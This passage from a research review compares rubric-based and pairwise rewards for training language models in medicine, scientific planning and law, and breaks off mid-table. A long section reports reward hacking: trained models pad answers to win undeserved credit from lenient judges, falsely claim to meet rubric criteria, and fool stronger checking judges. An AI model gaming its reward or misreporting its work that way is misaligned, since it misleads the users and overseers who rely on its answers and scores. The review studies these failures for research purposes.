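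Fan and Yoon tested the result on PubMedQA, where the model reads the summary of a medical study and answers a question with yes, no or maybe. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 44.2% to 70.0% with an ordinary rubric and GRPO, and to 76.8% with the full method. Although the answers are checkable, these gains offer limited independent support for rubrics, because one of the six criteria in each training rubric was the correct decision. Three other training algorithms reached 76.2% to 76.6%, and Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once.

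On the hardest HealthBench conversations, Qwen3-8B's accuracy score rose from 4.2 to 7.2 with the physicians' original rubrics and to 10.3 with the full method, which revises the rubrics during training. Fan and Yoon also trained a fresh copy of a smaller model on the final version of its rubrics. The copy scored 9.0, barely above its starting score of 8.8 and well below the 13.0 the model had reached while the rubrics were changing. By the end of training, the method had changed the wording or a label of 45% of the criteria at least once. A rubric adapted to one model's mistakes may therefore be less reusable than the one the physicians wrote. Fan and Yoon also found that the reward can rise while stronger judges' scores fall.

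### Rubrics from scientific papers

Scientists rarely write rubrics, but their papers record what a sound study of a problem had to include. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used such papers to train models to plan research. The team, led from Meta, collected papers from major machine learning conferences and had one model extract from each a research goal, a list of criteria and a summary of the paper's solution. A second model selected the ten best criteria for each goal. The team obtained 6,872 training goals this way without paying experts to write for the project.

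One goal is to improve the instructions that language models read before using a software tool. Some of the criteria repeat requirements from the goal, such as full automation. Others come from the paper's own solution, such as the requirement that the plan compare successive versions of the instructions to decide when to stop revising them. The criteria taken from the solution pass on what the researchers learned by doing the work, but they can also penalise a sound plan that solves the problem differently.

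The model in training, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, writes eight plans for each goal, and an unchanged copy of the same model grades them. The copy is no more expert than the model it grades, but it has the rubric, and checking a plan against a list is easier than writing a good plan. For each criterion, the copy also checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The criterion counts as met only if that part follows all seven. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words. The team added the limit because plans had grown much longer in early experiments.

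In tests on a smaller model, training worked best with both parts of the marking scheme, the paper-specific criteria and the general guidelines. The share of criteria the model met, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 12.0% to 29.7% with both parts, but only to about 20% with either one missing. Training the model to imitate summaries of the papers' solutions lowered the share to 3.4%. The model copied the summaries' style, down to the opening word, but began to ignore requirements stated in the goal. However, the summaries were vague and written by a model, so this result is weak evidence about solutions that scientists write themselves.

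### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to judge the plans. For each of 100 new goals, three experts compared a plan the model wrote before training with one it wrote after. At 45 minutes per comparison, the study took 225 hours. Because experts judged the plans as a whole, this is the strongest evidence here that training with rubrics can improve work in experts' overall judgment.

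| Question put to the experts | Trained model preferred |
| --- | --- |
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which proposes the sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model for 31 goals and the original for 2. The average usefulness score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan.

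The last two rows show the drawbacks of these gains. The trained model's plans were more thorough but also more complicated, and a graduate student might find them harder to carry out. Economy of effort was among the seven guidelines, but the copy that did the marking was poor at judging it. Its marks showed the plans becoming more economical, while Claude Sonnet 4's assessments showed the opposite. The experts could weigh thoroughness against effort themselves, and overall they still preferred the trained model.

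The study doesn't show whether rubrics are the best way to achieve this, because the experts compared the trained model only with its starting point, not with a model trained on expert comparisons or on carefully written plans. Nobody carried out the planned research, so the row about better results contains predictions.

Goel and colleagues also trained models on medical papers and on preprints from eight fields, including physics and economics. Three leading models graded the trained models' plans against rubrics, and the grades showed relative improvements of 12% to 22%. These results deserve less confidence than the machine learning study because no medical researchers took part, and when such a jury of models compared the machine learning plans, its majority choices agreed only weakly with the experts' (a kappa of 0.30). Training on medical papers also improved plans for machine learning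 research by 15%, according to the jury, which suggests that the models learnt general habits of planning.

### Scientific questions with known answers

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 science questions with rubrics, then tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with an answer key. Its accuracy was up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than after training with marks the judge gave without a rubric. In medicine, the corresponding advantage was up to 31% on HealthBench, which is graded with rubrics. Training with rubrics therefore still helped on a test graded without them, but by much less.

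*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) derived its rubrics from about 100,000 technical documents in the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information's collection. The judge could consult material that the model being trained never saw. After training, Llama-3.1-8B earned 71.7% of the available reward on new rubrics. It also improved on GPQA and on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, none of which came from the documents. Since a wrong final answer earns nothing on these tests, the model must have learnt more than how to score well with the judge. But an improvement over the starting model doesn't by itself show that the documents' content was responsible, because practice in reasoning through technical questions could also have helped.

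*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to find which skills a model lacks. A language model sorted the criteria for 2,460 science questions into six skills, such as explaining mechanisms, designing experiments and assessing evidence. Each criterion applies to only one question, so grouping criteria by skill lets scores accumulate across questions. During training, the program finds the model's weakest skill on each question. If the model rarely shows that skill, the program steers half of the model's eight answers towards it and gives extra credit to answers that show it better. The steering stops once the model no longer needs it.

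The team applied this method and several others to Qwen3-4B:

| Training method | ResearchQA (rubrics) | GPQA-Diamond (answer key) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.5 | 42.8 |
| Imitating 606 worked answers | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without rubrics | 64.3 | 43.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with ordinary rubrics | 69.4 | 45.2 |
| Reinforcement learning guided by skills | 71.9 | 47.6 |

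The skill-based method did best on both tests. Different models marked the answers in training and in testing, so the trained model didn't simply learn one judge's habits, but no scientists compared the answers. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the method's lead over ordinary rubrics there is about five more correct answers.

Imitation did as well as ordinary rubrics on ResearchQA, although it used only 606 examples, but it did poorly on medical advice and research plans. The studies used different models, tasks and sources of worked answers, and Huang and colleagues did not investigate why imitation succeeded on ResearchQA. Its poor results elsewhere may be due as much to the particular answers the models imitated as to the format.

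## Rubrics and comparisons in law

In medicine and science, a rubric's author can often start from an answer that experts accept, but two competent lawyers can reach opposite conclusions on the same facts and both do good work. Lawyers also have to argue for a client, so the quality of their work depends partly on which arguments they press, which they leave out and how they try to persuade a particular judge.

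A strong brief can lose on bad facts, so winning is a poor check on these qualities. Yang and colleagues warn that a scoring method that picked out the winners' briefs might only be measuring the strength of the facts or the judge's preferences.

Experts' grades also vary a great deal. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 law professors in the US each marked one set of essays, with no guide to how to score them. The reliability was 0.58 for one professor's marks alone and 0.96 for the average of all 17. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each script, and all of them had a model solution. The highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

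A point scheme narrows the spread of marks, but it can penalise a legitimate answer. German courts don't allow examiners to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. Suppose an exam gives four points for deciding whether a contract exists and six for working out the damages. A student who argues defensibly that there was no contract never reaches damages. If the examiner gives 4 out of 10, the student is penalised for a defensible answer, but 4 out of 4 would give full marks for much less work. Nagl, who uses the same numbers, concludes that the examiner has to set a rule for such cases.

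*LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) describes legal work as better or worse rather than right or wrong, and accepts that experts may reasonably disagree about which answer is better. It therefore ranks answers by the pairwise choices of several attorneys.

### How JudgmentBench compared the two formats

To compare rubrics with pairwise choices, Yang and colleagues needed a standard of quality that came from neither, so they built one into the answers. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that former attorneys at large firms had written for Harvey. The tasks include revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour and drafting questions for potential jurors. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria.

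Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote answers at three levels. The team instructed it to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. They generated 50 versions of each answer so that the results would not depend on one unusually good or bad text. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience found the differences between levels realistic. The differences were also fairly subtle. GPT-5.4 preferred the higher of two neighbouring levels only 67% to 69% of the time, and the team had rejected some methods that produced more obvious differences.

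The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years' experience, with a median of 10. Eleven took part through the pro bono programmes of the two large US firms where they worked, and Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level. The lawyer either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in all three possible pairs, then switched to the other format for the next task. Both formats therefore required three judgments per task.

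| | Rubric scores | Pairwise comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgments collected | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Win rate (higher level scored or chosen above lower) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

### Why the two measures differ so much

The win rates for rubrics and comparisons are only 13 percentage points apart, although the rank correlation makes rubrics look almost useless and comparisons almost perfect. The win rate measures individual judgments, and guessing would give 50%. A lawyer comparing two answers still disagreed with the intended order about one time in three.

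The rank correlation measures how accurately the panel as a whole ranks the three levels. For each task, the team pooled all the lawyers' judgments, using the Bradley-Terry model for comparisons and average scores for rubrics, and then checked the resulting order. With three levels, the correlation for a task is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders would average 0.

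Pooling turns a modest individual advantage into a large collective one. On average, about 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels for each task. If each of them independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. The pooled results were close to this:

| Levels compared | Tasks ordered correctly by rubrics | Tasks ordered correctly by comparisons |
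| --- | --- | --- |
| Good and intermediate | 60% | 93% |
| Excellent and good | 53% | 83% |
| Excellent and intermediate | 57% | 97% |

Recruiting more lawyers would not necessarily make the rubric scores put the levels in the right order. As the number of scores grows, their averages converge on the order that the rubric's criteria produce. If the criteria don't capture the differences between the levels, that order will be wrong even if every lawyer applies them carefully.

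The rank correlation is the better guide for a developer who collects training data by asking a panel about every pair of answers. A developer who pays for only one judgment per pair should expect results closer to the win rate.

### How much of the advantage came from length

Answers intended to be better were almost always longer. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, and always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. The lawyers chose the answer with the higher intended quality only 66.9% of the time, so they did not follow that rule closely, but length could still have influenced them.

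Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the difference in length. They kept each excellent answer and had Claude write a new, longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent answer had 1,200 words and the weaker one 800, the new version would have about 1,600. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these new pairs. They had chosen the excellent answer in 70.3% of the original pairs, but chose it in only 43.7% of the new ones, where it was shorter.

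To estimate the role of length, the team assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answers as much as being shorter now hurt them. If *L* is the effect of length and *Q* is the effect of everything else,

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives 0.133 for *L* and 0.070 for *Q*, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. Everything else accounts for about 34%, but this estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 57%.

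On these figures, lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time if both answers were equally long, slightly above the 54.2% win rate for rubrics. However, the follow-up didn't include rubric scoring, so we don't know whether reversing the lengths would also have lowered the rubrics' win rate.

An effect of length isn't necessarily a bias, since the rewritten answers may also have gained useful analysis. But the size of the difference in length didn't seem to matter in the original data. Lawyers chose the higher level 64% of the time when the answers differed by fewer than about 340 words, and 66% when they differed by more than 960. This fits a habit of favouring whichever answer is longer, which would also help explain how lawyers could choose in under two minutes.

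### Why the rubrics did so poorly

Most criteria did not distinguish between the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared two answers at different levels on a single criterion, both received the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. The excellent answer got more points than the intermediate one in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Total scores varied widely, so the lawyers were not giving every answer full marks. They agreed only moderately when they scored the same answer, with a reliability of 0.44.

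The team examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% were relevant, in that they concerned one of the six qualities in Claude's instructions. Most of these were about completeness, though, and an answer can meet a criterion for mentioning a clause whether its discussion of the clause is shrewd or routine.

All eight model judges that the team tested recovered the intended order better from comparisons than from rubrics. With rubrics, GPT-5.4 did worse than guessing, at 42.7%. On average it gave excellent answers more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4), but it also deducted more for faults (3.0 against 1.9), so the excellent answers scored slightly lower overall. Without the deductions, it ranked excellent answers above intermediate ones on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores. A developer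 who uses a model judge in training might therefore get poor results from a rubric because of a problem that doesn't appear when lawyers apply it.

### Easier judgment, tacit quality or weak rubrics

Lawyers may do better with comparisons because choosing between two texts is easier than scoring one. They may also recognise strategic judgment or persuasive force that no one wrote into the criteria. If this tacit knowledge were the main reason, the most experienced lawyers should benefit most from comparing. They benefited least:

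| Years of experience | Lawyers | Win rate, comparisons | Win rate, rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

This fits the idea that comparing is easier, since an easier task should help junior lawyers too. But the groups are small, and the table measures agreement with Claude's instructions rather than skill at judging legal work. A partner who prefers a short memo with one firm recommendation would often reject the "excellent" answer, so the low figure for senior lawyers could reflect expertise that the three levels don't capture.

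Prompting also improved all six qualities together, whereas a real brief may be thorough but unclear. Yang and colleagues had Claude write answers that were stronger in some qualities than others, for example with excellent precision but intermediate nuance. GPT-5.4 again did better with comparisons, by about the same margin, but no lawyers judged these answers.

The rubrics may have been weak. Nagl objects that nobody had validated them against graded answers, and that real answers differ in which legal issues they address, a difference that rubrics are good at recording. The review cites a study of 205 student scripts from four US law school finals. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' grades at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used their rubrics, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it didn't. Comparing scripts in pairs with the rubric did no better than scoring them with it. The study shows that a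 good legal rubric can separate strong work from weak, but not how lawyers would perform, because a model did the grading and the standard was the professor's own grade.

JudgmentBench can't show which explanation is right. A more decisive experiment would give the same lawyers better rubrics, hold length constant and use answers whose quality a separate panel had established. JudgmentBench's tasks all come from US commercial practice, so it also provides little evidence about criminal or family law, or about other legal systems.

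### Training on the issues a court decided

JudgmentBench shows how well lawyers' judgments recovered an intended order. It did not train any models, so it does not show whether a model trained on comparisons would do better legal work than one trained with rubrics. Yang and colleagues released their data partly so that others could fit a reward model to each kind of judgment and compare the two. Guha likewise lists the use of tested legal judges in training among the problems that *LegalBench2* opens up.

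Research on training with legal rubrics has mostly drawn on court decisions instead. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) uses 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments from LBOX, a legal database whose company employs one of the researchers. A model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turned each judgment into a tree of issues, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each. In one case, a beneficiary sues an insurer for payment after a death. The claim depends on whether the death was an insured accident, which depends on whether it was sudden, fortuitous and external.

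The model in training reads the facts and predicts the court's order, explaining its reasoning. It earns 5 points for the right order. With *N* issues below the main claim, it also earns 2/N points for each issue it discusses and another 3/N if it reaches the court's conclusion on that issue. The insurance case has four such issues. A response that predicts the order correctly, discusses three issues and gets two of them right earns

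5 + 3 × (2/4) + 2 × (3/4) = 8

A response that predicts the right order without discussing any of the issues earns 5. A reward based only on the final order would give it the same score as a response that also discusses the issues.

The team trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, with each kind of reward. Its average score on 300 new cases rose from 4.02 to 4.77 when trained with the issue trees and to 4.31 when trained with the final order alone. The larger gain partly reflects training on the same scoring system used in the test. But the model trained with issue trees also predicted the final order correctly more often than the model rewarded only for that prediction, which suggests that rewarding the intermediate reasoning helped. Lee and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

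The trained model discussed fewer issues than before, even though the reward gave points for discussing them. Omitting one of four issues loses at most 1.25 points, while a wrong final order loses 5. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learnt to avoid subtle issues because a mistake on one could make the main conclusion wrong. A lawyer preparing for trial needs to know about those issues, including the ones that may be decided against the client. Giving the untrained model relevant statutes and precedents produced a smaller gain, about 0.4 points, but improved both coverage and accuracy.

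Seven licensed Korean lawyers helped to check the rubrics. In two separate groups, they marked which issues various models had discussed and decided correctly, and the groups' scores agreed closely (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). They did not judge the overall quality of the answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rather than the lawyers, scored the trained models. The team had also excluded cases that were likely to depend on a judge's discretion, such as claims for pain and suffering. Excluding them makes the reward more reliable but removes many of the cases in which lawyers would most need judgment.

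### Training on qualities that experts named

*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese law, starts from experts' general account of good legal writing instead of the issues in one case. Its legal experts listed what a good answer needs, then looked for further requirements in models' mistakes. The requirements fall into three groups, called style (wording and sentence structure), element (the people, facts, statutes and decisions in a case) and chain (the order and soundness of the reasoning).

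A program scores style by measuring how closely a text resembles 1,000 real Chinese judgments, for instance in sentence length. A model judge scores the elements, and either a program or a model scores the chain. These scores often tie, as the criteria in JudgmentBench did. The team therefore collected answers from five models, paired those with different scores, and trained a separate reward model for each part on the pairs. These pairwise comparisons come from rubric scores, not from lawyers' choices.

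The team then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each part. They first taught each copy to imitate the highest-scoring answers to 1,000 questions, then used reinforcement learning on another 1,000. The alternative reward was based on a check of the final answer or, for style, on overlap with a reference text.

| Training | Style (out of 10) | Element (average, %) | Chain (overall score) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
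| None | 3.1 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Imitation only | 7.3 | 60.6 | 56.0 |
| Imitation, then the alternative reward | 8.4 | 60.9 | 55.3 |
| Imitation, then the reward model | 8.5 | 66.7 | 56.4 |

The gain on elements is the most convincing, because those tests have answer keys. For example, accuracy in predicting the length of a prison sentence rose from 46.8% after imitation to 56.7% with the reward model, compared with 47.6% with the alternative reward. The advantage on style and chain was small. Cai and colleagues used only automatic tests, so practising lawyers did not judge the trained models. They also did not train one model to be good at all three parts, which a client would want.

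PLawBench, a test of Chinese legal practice, has about 12,500 criteria, which experts wrote for individual tasks. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study how a reward should add up criteria that depend on one another. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for calculating compensation, but the calculation makes sense only if the answer has identified the right legal claim. An ordinary weighted sum gives the 10 points even if it hasn't. The paper's method reduces them to 6 or 2 if the earlier step is missing, depending on how strongly the two are linked, and to 0 if the later criterion shouldn't apply at all.

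With this change, Qwen2.5-7B's score on PLawBench rose from 68.4 to 75.2, averaged over three runs. A rule that removed all credit after a missing step scored 65.0, lower than the ordinary sum. These are rubric scores, not lawyers' opinions of the answers. The method also conflicts with German exam law, under which examiners must not penalise an error again in the steps that follow from it. The right way to add up a legal rubric depends on its purpose, because a correct calculation based on the wrong claim is useless to a client, but a student may deserve credit for it.

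In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) have a model write the criteria. Their system searches statutes, precedents, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines, then predicts the charge and prison term in a criminal case. A model compares successful and failed attempts at the same case and identifies which search queries made the difference. If a defendant borrowed a phone and ran off with it, searching for the elements of fraud is less useful than searching for whether the victim meant to hand over the property, which separates fraud from theft. The model uses these comparisons to write criteria that reward better queries, and it revises the criteria as the system improves. Experts contributed indirectly, since the team studied how they search before designing the method. The court's decision determines which attempts count as successful, so the criteria reflect what leads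 to the recorded verdict, not what a lawyer would find persuasive.

Expert-written legal rubrics are more common in tests, such as PRBench and *LexRubric* (2026), for which legal practitioners and doctoral researchers wrote criteria for each question. An answer with a serious mistake can still score high on such a test. Nagl describes a Polish study based on the exam for judges of public procurement appeals. A model grader received the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores between 8 and 37.

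## What goes wrong when a model is trained to satisfy a rubric

The flawed judgments in the Polish study scored high even though nobody had trained the model on the committee's criteria. Training on a rubric can make flawed but high-scoring answers more common, because it reinforces the answers that score best.

A rubric that works well for grading can still work badly for training. Among ordinary replies to a worried parent, those that name the right warning signs probably also tend to give clear advice, since both take medical knowledge. A rubric that checks only the warning signs would therefore rank these replies fairly well. During training, however, a model may produce replies that list many signs but give poor advice, and the rubric would reinforce them. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises without an improvement in the quality it is meant to measure.

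*HealthBench* includes an actual case like the invented one about the baby, in which the user writes only "My baby has a fever." In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained with rubrics answered in 10,890 characters. Physicians had written two criteria for this case, one of which requires that emergency advice not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. A model judge marked both criteria unmet.

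Two faults can lead to such answers. The judge may misapply a criterion, for instance by accepting "look out for anything worrying" as a list of warning signs. Or the rubric may omit something, so that even a perfect judge gives full marks to a reply like B.

### A judge that gives credit too easily

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured the two faults separately. The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using mostly machine-made rubrics from the RubricHub collection. The training judge was either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

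Before training, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on medical criteria gave credit that the panel's majority refused, and 6.8% refused credit that the majority gave. During training, the team looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
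| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the model's new credit was for things the panel did not find in its answers. Undeserved credit raises the reward as much as deserved credit and is often easier to get, so training favors answers that the judge credits by mistake, and the mistakes don't average out. Versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in undeserved credit in medicine. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

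The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited a point that the answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the exact one. For example, if the criterion is "gives the reason: under three months, with 38 °C or more", a lenient judge might pass a reply that mentions the temperature but not the age. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in almost the same proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

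A model can also learn to claim that its answers satisfy the rubric when they don't. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly made this claim even when the derivation or explanation the user had requested was missing. When a judge regraded the suspect answers and had to quote supporting text for each criterion about content, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.40.

Better judges reduce the problem without removing it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, reports that models trained with judges that reason before scoring still produced answers that fooled the stronger judge meant to catch the hacking. In the Scale AI study, GPT-OSS-120B matched human experts' verdicts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the 15–21% may be ordinary disagreement between similarly good judges.

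### A rubric that rewards putting things in

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it did not.

The panel also rated the answers on seven-point scales without using a rubric. These are the changes from the original model to the trained one:

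| Quality | RubricHub questions | HealthBench questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this pattern to what the rubrics reward. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria met by the model being trained rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to any answer without knowing more medicine, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

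Experts can list what an answer needs much more easily than all the ways it can mislead. A physician could write down in a few minutes what the reply about the ten-week-old should include, but couldn't list every way it might do harm. It might blame teething, get a dose wrong, sound too sure that the cause is viral, or spend a page on thermometers. The physician can ban each fault they think of, but the model may produce one in training that nobody thought of.

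*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) audited rubric exploits and found that they usually added content. Fewer than 1% were short, correct answers that left out something the rubric had failed to request. The added content may be false. In a test in *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), an answer that wrongly gave a definite probability of 0.0% earned 64 points more than an honest one.

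The evidence for this explanation is correlational. When the model met more inclusion criteria on a question, its answer tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of false ones. The answers also nearly tripled in length, and they may contain more errors just because they are longer. Nobody retrained the model with a different balance of criteria to see whether the damage shrank, and the team trained each version only once.

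The judges without a rubric were also models, and their instructions may have skewed the result. The judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable, but it penalizes the kind of answer that the training produced. No physicians compared the two models' answers.

HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are better balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on what an answer should include and 22.5% on what it should avoid. On HealthBench questions, the panel chose the same winner with and without the rubric 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% on RubricHub questions. This suggests that the physicians' rubrics capture more of what makes an answer good, although the questions also differed. But the model had not trained on these rubrics, so training could not have exploited their gaps. The smaller declines in the table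 also aren't evidence that the physicians' criteria are better, because the judges who gave those ratings didn't use them.

### Criteria that make up for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a study partly carried out at the Chinese company ByteDance, puts more of the blame on adding up points. Under a weighted sum, a model that misses the one decision that matters can recover the points with easier material. The researchers checked this before any training by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

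| Edit | Weighted sum | Protocol-level rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With the weighted sum, an answer could lose its most important advice, gain one medical term and come out about six points ahead.

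The paper's remedy, the protocol-level rubric in the last column, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

score = weight of the groups met in full / weight of all groups

Each group also has a failure clause, which names something that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. For example, the short rubric for the ten-week-old could have an urgency group worth 18 points (says "tonight", doesn't advise waiting) and an advice group worth 7 (warning signs, retaking the temperature). The failure clause for urgency could be "the reader reaches the instruction only after other advice". The three replies would then score:

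| Reply | Weighted sum | Groups | Groups with failure clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: short, "tonight" first | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| B: long, "tonight" last | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| C: "tonight", but wait an hour first | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Grouping alone makes C lose, because its advice to wait then cancels the credit for "tonight". B loses only because of the failure clause, which required someone to foresee that a reply might bury the instruction.

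The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each kind of reward and scored it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's physician consensus criteria, which the training rubrics did not include.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
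| Weighted sum, with critical criteria worth more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, plus a criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Groups with failure clauses, plus the extra criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

The lower limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Badly chosen weights don't explain it either. A single overall mark did as well as the groups, which is consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that training with overall marks produced better models than training with fixed weights.

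The table also supports the explanation that rubrics omit things. Adding one criterion, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, recovered 8 of the 28 points lost. Grouping the existing criteria recovered 9. Making both changes recovered 17, so the effects of the two faults seem to add up, but the model was still 11 points below where it started. However, the added criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria check, so its gain may be weak evidence about other omissions.

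The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave these scores. It agreed with physicians' verdicts nearly as well as physicians agree with one another, but it had also written the groups. When it compared answers without a rubric, it usually chose those from the model trained with protocol-level rubrics over those from the untrained model, while GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the untrained model's answers. The effect also depends on the task. Training with a weighted sum lowered appropriateness in science and dialogue as well, but raised it by 16 points in writing, and the paper doesn't explain why.

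### Finding the gaps before training does

The most obvious fix is to add negative criteria, but someone has to write them and the judge has to apply them well. Checking that an answer contains no medical errors takes far more knowledge than checking that it mentions dehydration. In JudgmentBench, GPT-5.4 ranked legal answers better once the researchers removed the deductions.

A developer can look for criteria missing from a rubric by trying to cheat it. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad answer that earns full marks, a second confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. For a question about the capital of France, an answer that correctly named Paris but placed it in Asia passed the first rubric. After up to seven rounds, scoring with the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, up from 70.1%,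 with hardly any increase in the number of criteria. When possible faults were described but no bad answers were written, the figure was only 71.7%. Shankar and colleagues similarly observed that software practitioners needed to see real outputs before they knew their own criteria.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), another study led from Scale AI, argues that a rubric most needs to be accurate about very good answers. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the factor for an answer with a reward of 0.9 is about 55 times the factor for one with a reward of 0.5. A rubric that confuses two poor answers therefore does little harm, since the trained model will rarely write either. But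 if it ranks the best answers wrongly, training moves the model towards the wrong ones.

The team therefore collected answers from strong models and had GPT-4.1 compare the two that scored highest under the current rubric. GPT-4.1 turned the differences into new or sharper criteria, and the process repeated with the revised rubric. These are the results of training Qwen3-8B-Base on medical questions:

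| Training | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
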